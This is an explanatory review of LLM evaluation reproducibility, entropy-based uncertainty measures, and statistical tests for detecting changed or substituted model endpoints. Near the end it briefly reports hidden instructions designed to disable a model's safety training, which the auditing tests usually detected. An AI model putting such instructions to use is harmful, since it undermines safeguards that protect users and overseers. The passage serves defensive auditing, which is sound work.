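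Other claims of improvement held up. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, outperformed it on both AIME'24, where it averaged 37.0%, and AIME'25. Training on worked solutions from stronger models produced larger gains. OpenThinker scored 30.5%, compared with 12.3% for its base model.

To find out why published scores disagree, Hochlehnert and colleagues varied one condition at a time:

- Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8.
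- Omitting the prompt format on which a model was trained lowered its score, as did an output limit that cut off long answers.
- One model scored 22.2% on AIME'24 with one evaluation package and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both.
- Running the same model on five computer clusters produced differences of up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.

The evidence that hardware affects scores is weaker than it looks. If the cluster results are averages of ten seeds, as most of the AIME'24 results are, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of five clusters. The 6-point difference could easily be chance, and the 8-point difference is weaker evidence than it would be alone because it is the largest of several.

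Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about prompts in *Why Benchmarking is Hard*. Four common software packages use four different prompts and three different default temperatures for GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions. When Epoch AI varied both with the gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Effects have been larger with other models and tests. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) found that paraphrasing the prompts changed accuracy by up to 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and that reordering the answer choices changed accuracy by up to 6.1% on another test, AGIEval.

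The harness matters more for agents. According to Epoch AI, switching the agent harness on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The API used to access the model can matter as much. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own API and the standard one.

Epoch AI also sent the same GPQA questions to open-weight models through several providers. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and some enforced lower output limits than they advertised. One route through Amazon Bedrock dropped the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three levels. Newly released models fared worse than established ones. The experiment exaggerates the differences that a careful evaluator would publish, because it counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers.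 Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it reports a score.

A single setting can change a score more than all this variation does. The largest Jais 3 model scores 77% on AA-LCR-Ar with high reasoning effort and 25% with low effort. A reader who sees one of these scores without the effort setting cannot tell what a rerun should produce.

Independent evaluations can produce similar scores. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA results with its standardized runs, using the best model it had tested from each developer, and found that most were close. GPQA is a favourable case for reproduction because it needs no tools and its multiple-choice answers are easy to mark.

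### What publications leave out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with the documents, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite. The reports used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed version in the meantime.

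They then rated 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the test, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the failures. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older, simpler tests averaged 0.66. Only two of the 12 gave complete model settings, and none of the agent papers identified the exact software environment. The sample is small and one person did all the scoring, so the averages are rough.

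The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem in about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. Settings were missing most often from developers' own reports. The audit uses structured records, so it may count a setting as missing when a developer stated it only in the text of a report.

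An audit by Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, so readers usually have no second score to compare. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences must be due to chance, especially on short benchmarks.

Error bars are also uncommon. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of language model evaluation papers that used statistical validation fell from 32.6% to 28.0%.

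Claims about a training method also need repeated training runs. Testing one finished model many times shows how much its answers vary, but training it again with another seed might produce a better or worse model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Four mentioned more than one training run or a spread across runs, but none of the 26 from 2024 onwards did. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined the descriptions that developers publish with fine-tuned models and found that 73% gave evaluation scores but only 1.5% gave results from more than one training run.

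### Models that nobody can rerun

Even a complete description of an evaluation is not enough to reproduce it if the model is no longer available. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, traced the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34.3% of those 20,575 papers. For 1,348 papers, they had shut down every closed model used, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

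These figures are probably out of date. *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes that OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o3-mini and several other models for shutdown on October 23, 2026. GPT-4 appeared in more of the audited papers than any other closed model. *Do Repetitions Matter?* used o3-mini as one of its eight models, so the shutdown would prevent a full repeat of that study little more than a year after it appeared.

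Some results soon become impossible to reproduce because the models are no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports measurements of 15 models taken between May 30 and June 11, 2026. Ten of those models were unavailable by August 17, and the first group became unavailable five days after the measurements ended.

Providers can also change a model without renaming it, so two papers that tested "GPT-4o" six months apart may have tested different models. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. An exact version identifies the model that produced a result but does not guarantee that the model will stay available. Anyone who has saved an open-weight model's files can run it again. Papers can specify which revision to run, as Jais 3 does for every open-weight model in its comparisons.

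After a closed model is withdrawn, other teams can still regrade its stored outputs and recalculate the statistics. They can also run the test on a successor to see whether the conclusion holds for a newer model, but a different score would not show that the original result was wrong.

### What a report must state

Hochlehnert and colleagues, Moghadasi and Ghaderi, and Dong and colleagues all propose reporting standards. Their proposals overlap, and the studies of variance suggest some additions. For another team to check a result, a report should include:

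- the exact model version or file revision, the provider and endpoint, and the dates of the runs;
- the version of the benchmark, the number of items, and any items left out, with the reason;
- the harness version, the full prompts, the available tools, and the limits on steps, time and memory;
- a fixed identifier for the software environment, such as a container digest, because a container's name can later point to different contents;
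- the temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, output limit and random seeds, and, for a model that the team runs itself, the serving software, hardware and number format;
- the version of the grader, including the prompt and settings of any model judge, and the treatment of timeouts and failed requests;
- the number of evaluation runs and training runs, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best of several attempts;
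- the standard deviation between runs and a standard error, with a statement of whether it applies to these items or to similar new ones, and paired differences for any comparison of models;
- the result of every attempt at every item, with the raw outputs where it is safe to release them;
- the cost in tokens and money, so that another team can judge whether it can afford a rerun;
- any announced retirement date for the model, and what others can still check after that date.

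## What does entropy reveal about the spread of a model's answers?

Marking each attempt right or wrong discards information about the wrong answers. A model that fails an item in three of ten attempts may give the same wrong answer all three times or three different ones. *Entropy*, a measure that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, distinguishes the two cases.

### Ten answers to one question

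Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and gives answer A seven times, B twice and C once. If p is the share of each answer, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the different answers:

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

Rarer answers have a larger log₂(1/p), which measures how surprising an answer is. Entropy is the average surprise. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and highest if all the answers are equally common. Two equally common answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The 1.16 bits in the example correspond to about 2.2 equally common answers. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in *nats*. The same ten answers have an entropy of 0.80 nats.

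The table compares entropy with p(1 − p), the variance of right-or-wrong scoring, when A is the correct answer.

| Ten answers | Share correct | p(1 − p) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 A, 3 B | 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 7 A, 2 B, 1 C | 70% | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 7 A, 1 B, 1 C, 1 D | 70% | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| 10 B | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0% | 0 | 3.32 |

Entropy is useful when a question has several possible wrong answers, or when it has no answer key and an evaluator cannot calculate p, the probability that the model answers correctly. On a true/false question, entropy adds no information beyond p, because p determines it. Entropy cannot replace p(1 − p) in the standard error of a score, because the standard error depends on how often the model is right, regardless of which wrong answers it gives.

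### Tokens, strings and meanings

An evaluator can calculate entropy for the next token, for the whole text of an answer or for its meaning.

*Token entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the next token, usually averaged over the whole answer. It can be calculated from a single answer, but only if the provider returns the probabilities. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues could not calculate it for GPT-5.4 in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) because they received only one candidate per token. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), providers that do return probabilities typically compute them at temperature 1, regardless of the sampling temperature. Token entropy calculated from these probabilities would therefore not reflect a change in the temperature setting.

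*String entropy* treats every distinct text as a separate answer. Ten long answers rarely match word for word, so their string entropy is usually 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples, even if all ten mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* treats answers with the same meaning as one answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced this measure and illustrated it with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with 50% probability, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%, the string entropy is 0.94 nats. Combining the first two answers reduces the entropy to 0.33 nats.

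Token entropy and the entropy of final answers can move in opposite directions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), as cited by Liu (2026) in *The Alignment Tax*, found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised token entropy and lowered answer entropy. A model trained this way may vary its reasoning more and still reach the same conclusion more often. High token entropy is also ambiguous by itself, since it can come from useful exploration or from confusion (*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

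### How semantic entropy works

The standard method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, meaning that the first implies the second and vice versa, given the question. A language model judges this. It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and an answer that fits nowhere starts a new group.
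3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, use each group's share of the answers instead.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this number predicts errors. The paper focused on *confabulations*, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed might produce a different answer. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

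The researchers gave six open-weight models 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. For every question, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 to calculate the entropy, and graded a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1 as the model's best guess. They measured how well entropy identified wrong answers by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

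Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 pairings of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for string entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses probabilities. It also worked on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, after the researchers turned each claim into questions and had GPT-4 answer them again.

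Entropy values from the 2023 and 2024 papers are not directly comparable. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues weighted each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 estimate gives every observed group equal weight, which would change the result in the Paris example from 0.33 to 1.20 nats.

### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy has predicted errors less well on some newer models, mainly because all of a model's answers to a question often fall into one group, which makes the entropy zero. Pawar and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, and its AUROC with GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Among questions that models answered wrongly, the share whose answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

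Some of that apparent consistency probably came from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their *embeddings*, numerical representations of meaning, rather than by testing for entailment. Two answers that differ in a single figure can easily be similar enough to land in the same group. A related measure that uses the degree of similarity directly, without forming groups, reached 0.75 on the financial summaries, where standard semantic entropy reached 0.49, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

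Liu attributes the lack of variety to training on human preferences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all ten answers to a question formed a single group for 40% of 790 questions. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant and 28.5% after it. A Mistral model had a share of only 1.0% after such training, so the effect is not universal.

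Repeated sampling takes more compute with reasoning models, because each extra sample requires another long chain of thought. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of these models on 17 tasks. They used a measure closely related to entropy called agreement, which is the share of samples that match the most common answer. In mathematics, agreement between two samples predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as asking the model once how confident it was. Eight samples raised this to 0.79, but combining agreement with stated confidence reached 0.84 with only two. Agreement did better than stated confidence on the AIME competition problems, so which of the two predicts errors better depends on the task.

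These studies test whether entropy can identify wrong answers on a single date. For monitoring, entropy only has to change when the model does, so it can help detect drift even if it is poor at detecting errors. But an item with zero entropy can only show drift through an increase.

### Why ten answers give too low a figure

A small sample often misses rare answers, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. Suppose the model's true probabilities are 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C, so the true entropy is 1.16 bits. A sample of ten answers has a 35% chance of containing no C. The estimated entropy averages only 0.99 bits across samples of ten, and 0.83 bits across samples of five. No estimator is unbiased for every distribution, as *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* notes, but several reduce the bias.

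The standard *Miller–Madow correction* adds (m − 1)/(2n × ln 2) bits, where m is the number of different answers observed and n is the sample size. For 7 A, 2 B and 1 C, this is

1.16 + 2/(20 × 0.693) = 1.30 bits

This sample happens to match the true probabilities, so the correction makes the estimate too high. But over all samples of ten, the correction raises the average estimate from 0.99 to 1.10 bits, removing two thirds of the shortfall.

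The correction assumes that each possible answer has appeared many times, according to *Bias in O-Information Estimation*. This assumption often fails for open-ended questions. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), GPT-4o wrote programs for 175 problems, and measured entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples per problem to 2.23 with 30. A review of 21 estimators, *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems*, finds that Miller–Madow and similar corrections remain badly biased when the number of samples is small relative to the number of possible answers.

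Other corrections use the number of answers that appear only once, since many such answers suggest that others are still unseen. In the example, one of the ten answers appears only once, so the next answer has an estimated 90% chance of being one already seen. The Chao–Shen estimator, designed to measure ecological diversity when a sample has missed some species, multiplies the observed shares by this figure and gives extra weight to rare answers. It yields 1.45 bits for the ten answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with a similarity-based estimate of the number of meanings. On biomedical questions, this cut the mean squared error of ten-sample estimates, measured against 100-sample estimates, from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8. A Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needs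 41% fewer samples on average to detect errors equally well.

For monitoring, the simplest precaution is to draw the same number of answers on both dates, so that the bias cancels if nothing has changed. In the example, an evaluator who moved from five answers to ten would see entropy rise by an average of 0.16 bits even if the model had not changed. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides entropy by the logarithm of the sample size to make different sizes comparable, but this creates another distortion, because an even split between two answers gives 0.30 with ten samples and 0.15 with 100.

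### Grouping errors and temperature

Entropy rises if the judge separates answers that mean the same thing. Suppose four of the seven A answers read "Paris" and three read "It's Paris". An exact text comparison would produce groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, raising the entropy from 1.16 bits to 1.85. If the judge instead wrongly merged B with C, the entropy would fall from 1.16 bits to 0.88, and if it wrongly merged A with B, the entropy would fall to 0.47.

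The right grouping is sometimes a matter of opinion. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The judge put them in different groups, so semantic entropy wrongly indicated a confabulation. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human raters in Farquhar and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 87% of entailment judgments, and that GPT-4 agreed with them equally often.

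Changing how answers are grouped can affect the result more than most changes to a model would. In Liu's data, 40% of questions had a single group when answers were compared by pairs of adjacent words, and 79% did when they were grouped by embeddings. A more elaborate method isn't always better. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with a small entailment model on two sets of short-answer questions, and every method based on agreement became worse at predicting errors, by 1.1 to 2.6 points of AUROC.

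Temperature also affects entropy directly. For the three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, the entropy is 1.30 bits. It falls to 0.86 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.50 at temperature 2. Whole answers respond less predictably because many different texts share a meaning. In Liu's tests, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5, the highest setting. Kuhn and colleagues predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found the choice of sampling settings fairly unimportant. An evaluator looking for drift should keep the temperature fixed, preferably at the one users get.

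### Testing for a rise or fall

Known changes to a model can shift the entropy of its answers considerably. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 answers per question from two small models before and after reinforcement learning. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never answered correctly. Some protocols for repeated testing already use entropy, such as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that models recommend. But there is little evidence on how reliably comparing entropy with a baseline detects an unannounced update.

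To build such a baseline, the evaluator draws a fixed number of answers to each item, stores them and calculates the entropy of each item. On the later date, they draw the same number again. They should then group the old and new answers with the same version of the judge, since an updated judge could otherwise look like drift. The test uses the differences between the two dates:

change = average over items of (new entropy − old entropy)

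standard error = standard deviation of those differences / √(number of items)

As with scores, a change of more than 1.96 standard errors counts as a rise or fall.

A single item is rarely enough to detect a change in entropy. For the 70/20/10 item, entropy estimates from ten answers have a standard deviation of 0.35 bits, so the difference between two dates has a standard deviation of 0.49 bits. Only a change of more than 0.96 bits would stand out, which is almost as large as the average estimate of 0.99 bits. With 50 such items, the standard error of the average change is 0.07 bits. The evaluator would report an average change beyond 0.14 bits and would detect a true change of 0.2 bits about 80% of the time.

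An item whose baseline entropy is zero can appear to drift even when the model has not changed. A model that gives a different answer 5% of the time will still give identical answers in 60% of ten-run samples. If one answer in ten differs on the later date, the entropy rises from zero to 0.47 bits. Rises on some items can also cancel falls on others in the average, so the evaluator should check whether the differences on individual items vary more than they did between two baseline measurements.

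Token entropy is a signal that takes less computation to obtain when the provider reveals token probabilities. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained a small classifier to predict the quality of each answer from its pattern of token entropies, then averaged the predictions by type of conversation. For some models, these averages correlated closely with a model judge's scores (up to 0.91), but for others they did not. An evaluator would have to check the relationship for each model before relying on it.

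### Two blind spots

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an entropy of zero, just like one that is always right. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which 15 sampled answers and the temperature-zero answer all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for detecting these errors, against 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. The low figures follow almost automatically from how the cases were selected. More worryingly, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent ones.

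Other signals catch some of these errors. The larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, so a second model can serve as a check. Token probabilities are less reliable. Pawar and colleagues found that, depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of wrong answers that formed a single group had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct case. In monitoring, an update that changed 7 A, 2 B and 1 C into ten Bs would reduce the entropy from 1.16 bits to zero. If A is correct, the model has become more consistent but less accurate, so a fall in entropy is a good sign only if the score doesn't fall too.

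Entropy also stays the same when two answers swap frequencies. If the model gives 7 A, 2 B and 1 C this month and 2 A, 7 B and 1 C next month, the entropy is 1.16 bits both times, even though the most common answer has switched from A to B. If A or B is correct, the score shows the switch, because the success rate moves from 70% to 20% or the reverse. If both are wrong, or if the question asks for a recommendation and has no answer key, neither the score nor the entropy shows it. To detect the switch in those cases, the evaluator has to compare each answer's share in the two months, using a measure of distance between distributions.

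## How is the difference between two sets of outputs measured and tested?

A *divergence* can reveal a swap between two answers that leaves the entropy unchanged, because it measures how far apart two output distributions are.

### Three measures for a short list of answers

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) this month and Q = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) next month. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

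½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5

Total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.5, someone who saw a single answer and had to guess which of two months it came from could be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the distributions were identical.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average of log₂(p/q) over answers drawn from P:

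0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.90 bits

The KL divergence of P from Q measures how strongly an average answer from P favours P over Q as its source. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of P. At 0.9 bits per answer, ten answers typically provide 9 bits, or odds of about 500 to 1, for an evaluator who knows both distributions exactly.

Exchanging P and Q usually changes the result, though not in this symmetrical example. The divergence can also be infinite. If the old distribution contains only A and B, and C makes up 10% of the new one, the term for C is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0), which is treated as infinite. An infinite value is reasonable if C was impossible before, since a single C would then prove that the model had changed. But a small sample of old answers often misses rare ones, so the divergence can be infinite even if the model has not changed.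 Adding a small number to every count avoids this, but the result then depends on the number added.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), which includes every answer found in either:

½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M) ≈ 0.21 bits

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is the average information one answer gives about which month it came from. It is the same whichever month is put first, and it never exceeds 1 bit.

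### When almost every output is unique

Long answers rarely match word for word, so two samples of them usually have a total variation distance of 1 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 1 bit, even if the model has not changed. The evaluator has to compare some property of the texts instead.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (K-S test) compares a single numerical feature, such as length. If F(x) is the share of answers with a value of at most x, the test uses the largest gap between the old and new shares:

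D = maximum over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

For example, if 60% of the old answers and 45% of the new ones have at most 100 words, D is at least 0.15. The test can detect a change in the average, the spread or the shape of the distribution, but only for the chosen feature.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a *kernel*, a function k that scores the similarity of two answers:

MMD = average k within old + average k within new − 2 × average k between old and new

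If nothing has changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as answers within each set resemble one another, and the result is zero apart from chance. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. For example, "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match at two positions out of three. A stricter kernel, which counts only identical answers as similar, could in principle detect any difference given enough samples, but it detected a 4-bit compressed copy of a Llama model in only 5% of tests, compared with 93% for the position-matching kernel.

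*Energy distance* uses distances in place of similarities, so the signs are reversed:

E = 2 × average distance between old and new − average distance within old − average distance within new

*Persistent Convolution* (2026) applies this formula to embeddings. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) calculates the energy distance between embedded answers for each prompt and adds up the results.

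### Why an unchanged model shows a distance

Two samples from the same model differ by chance, so a distance measure that cannot be negative will average above zero even when nothing has changed. The total variation distance between two samples of ten answers from P averages 0.20, and with 100 answers in each sample it still averages about 0.07. A distance above zero is therefore not evidence of a change, as *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) notes.

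A *permutation test* shows how large a distance to expect from chance alone. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the evaluator can pool the answers, repeatedly divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the distance each time. The *p-value* is the share of divisions that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose three answers in January have 10, 12 and 14 words, and three in February have 13, 19 and 22. The average distance between the months is 6.22 words. The averages within the months, counting each answer's zero distance from itself, are 1.78 and 4.00. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 6.22 − 1.78 − 4.00, or about 6.67. There are ten ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three:

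| One group | Other group | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 13 | 14, 19, 22 | 8.44 |
| 10, 12, 14 (January) | 13, 19, 22 (February) | 6.67 |
| 10, 13, 14 | 12, 19, 22 | 5.78 |
| 12, 13, 14 | 10, 19, 22 | 5.78 |
| 10, 12, 19 | 13, 14, 22 | 2.22 |
| 10, 12, 22 | 13, 14, 19 | 2.22 |
| Each of the other four divisions | | 1.33 |

Two of the ten distances are 6.67 or more, so the p-value is 20%, and the longer February answers could easily be due to chance. All ten distances are positive, with an average of 3.64, because the zero distances within each group make it look more uniform than it is. Leaving out the zeros makes the average exactly zero and some of the ten distances negative. Gao and colleagues make the same correction to MMD. The correction doesn't change the p-value here, because the order of the ten distances stays the same.

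The p-value can't fall below 10% with three answers per date, or below 2.9% with four. Ten answers per date allow more than 92,000 divisions, so software tries a random selection of them. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, calculate the p-value as (1 + count)/(1 + B), where B is the number of random divisions and count is the number of those that give a distance at least as large as the real one. Adding 1 to both the top and bottom of the fraction includes the real division and prevents a p-value of zero. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) omits this step, so its 500 random divisions can produce a p-value of zero, which no finite number of divisions can justify.

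Applying the test to the swap between A and B shows how much evidence an evaluator loses by having to estimate both distributions. With ten answers in each month, about 10% of random divisions give a total variation distance of 0.5 or more, so even a change this large would not be significant. With 20 answers per month in the same proportions, fewer than 1% of random divisions give a distance of 0.5 or more.

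The test is valid only if the answers are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Answers to different prompts are not interchangeable, so *Behavioral Fingerprints* shuffles answers only within each prompt. Answers collected on the same day may also share a temporary disturbance, which would be counted as a change in the model. An evaluator who has collected answers on many days can protect against this by shuffling whole days instead of single answers.

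### Text features

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) applied the K-S test to text from five since-retired OpenAI models. Each model wrote 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. The researchers measured features such as word count, vocabulary, sentiment and perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model, in this case the older GPT-2. For perplexity, D ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 between successive models, and the test detected every difference. Between two halves of one model's output, D was at most 0.015 and the test gave no false alarms.

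They then imitated an update partway through data collection by replacing some of one model's texts with its successor's. With 11,000 texts per sample, comparing word counts detected a 3% difference in the mixture in 97% of comparisons, but never a 2% difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2% difference in 84% of comparisons. The test would be less sensitive in practice, because the samples here apparently shared most of their texts. In the perplexity tests, a 1% replacement produced a D of 0.003, while two fresh samples of that size would typically have a D of about 0.008 by chance.

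Detection depended heavily on the feature. The share of long words separated most pairs of models well but did not reveal even a 10% difference in these mixtures. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which feature will change can test many at once and divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). With 11,000 texts, this approach detected every 4% difference.

In another experiment, Dima and colleagues collected 3,000 book reviews from Llama 3 70B under each of three versions of the instructions. The first was unaltered. The second ended with a line telling the model to ignore a statement that it was the saddest model ever, and the third ended with the same line but with "happiest" in place of "saddest". The reviews looked much alike to a reader, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line and to 0.48 with the happy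 one. The K-S test distinguished all three sets of reviews.

### Comparing texts position by position

Gao and colleagues needed far fewer outputs, 250 from each version of a model. They asked models to continue 25 excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages and drew ten completions of up to 50 tokens for each excerpt. They compared full-precision models with compressed copies and with copies that had a hidden watermark. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, MMD with the position-matching kernel had a median power of 77.4%.

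Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit compression 79% of the time in Llama-3 8B and 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. It had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit versions. It easily detected when a model was replaced with one from another family, and it detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data.

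Many endpoints return characters rather than tokens, which makes differences harder to detect. Comparing characters reduced the test's power to detect 8-bit compression of Llama-3 8B from 79% to 30%, but increasing the number of completions per prompt from ten to 50 raised it to 96%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's released weights. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together.

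*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later used the same test on "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, and found that several outputs differed from the official models'. It warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Ranking each answer against a trusted copy

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare an API endpoint with a trusted copy of the model on the evaluator's own computer. For each prompt, they request one answer from the endpoint and generate 100 with the copy. They then score every answer by how predictable it is. Each token has a rank in the copy's list of candidates, with 1 for the most likely, and the score is the average logarithm of these ranks.

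Next they calculate the endpoint's position among the m answers from the copy:

r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint serves the same model, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The *Cramér–von Mises test* measures how far the n values of r, sorted from lowest to highest, depart from an even spread:

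ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The ranking takes place within each prompt, so differences between prompts cancel, as they do in a paired comparison. Zhu and colleagues also ran a K-S test on the same scores pooled across prompts. It was much less able to detect compression, probably because differences between prompts masked the differences between models.

One comparison of the rank test with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) used 100 requests to the endpoint and varied the share that went to a substitute model from zero to 100%. Averaged over all shares, the rank test's power to detect 4-bit copies was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral, compared with 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for MMD. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. Both usually detected hidden instructions designed to disable a model's safety training, with an average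 power of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD.

On one commercial endpoint, MMD detected a difference every time, while the rank test rarely did. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's detection rate fell to 21%.

### What each test needs and misses

| Test | What the evaluator needs | Amount of data in the study | Main blind spot |
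|---|---|---|---|
| K-S on text features | Old and new texts | 11,000 to 22,000 texts per sample | Changes that leave the chosen features alone |
| MMD with position matching | Old and new texts for the same prompts | 250 completions per sample | Changes in which words occur together |
| Energy distance on embeddings | Old and new texts and a fixed embedding model | Varies | Changes that barely affect the embedding |
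| Rank test | A trusted copy that reveals token ranks | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers from the copy | Different answers that are equally predictable |

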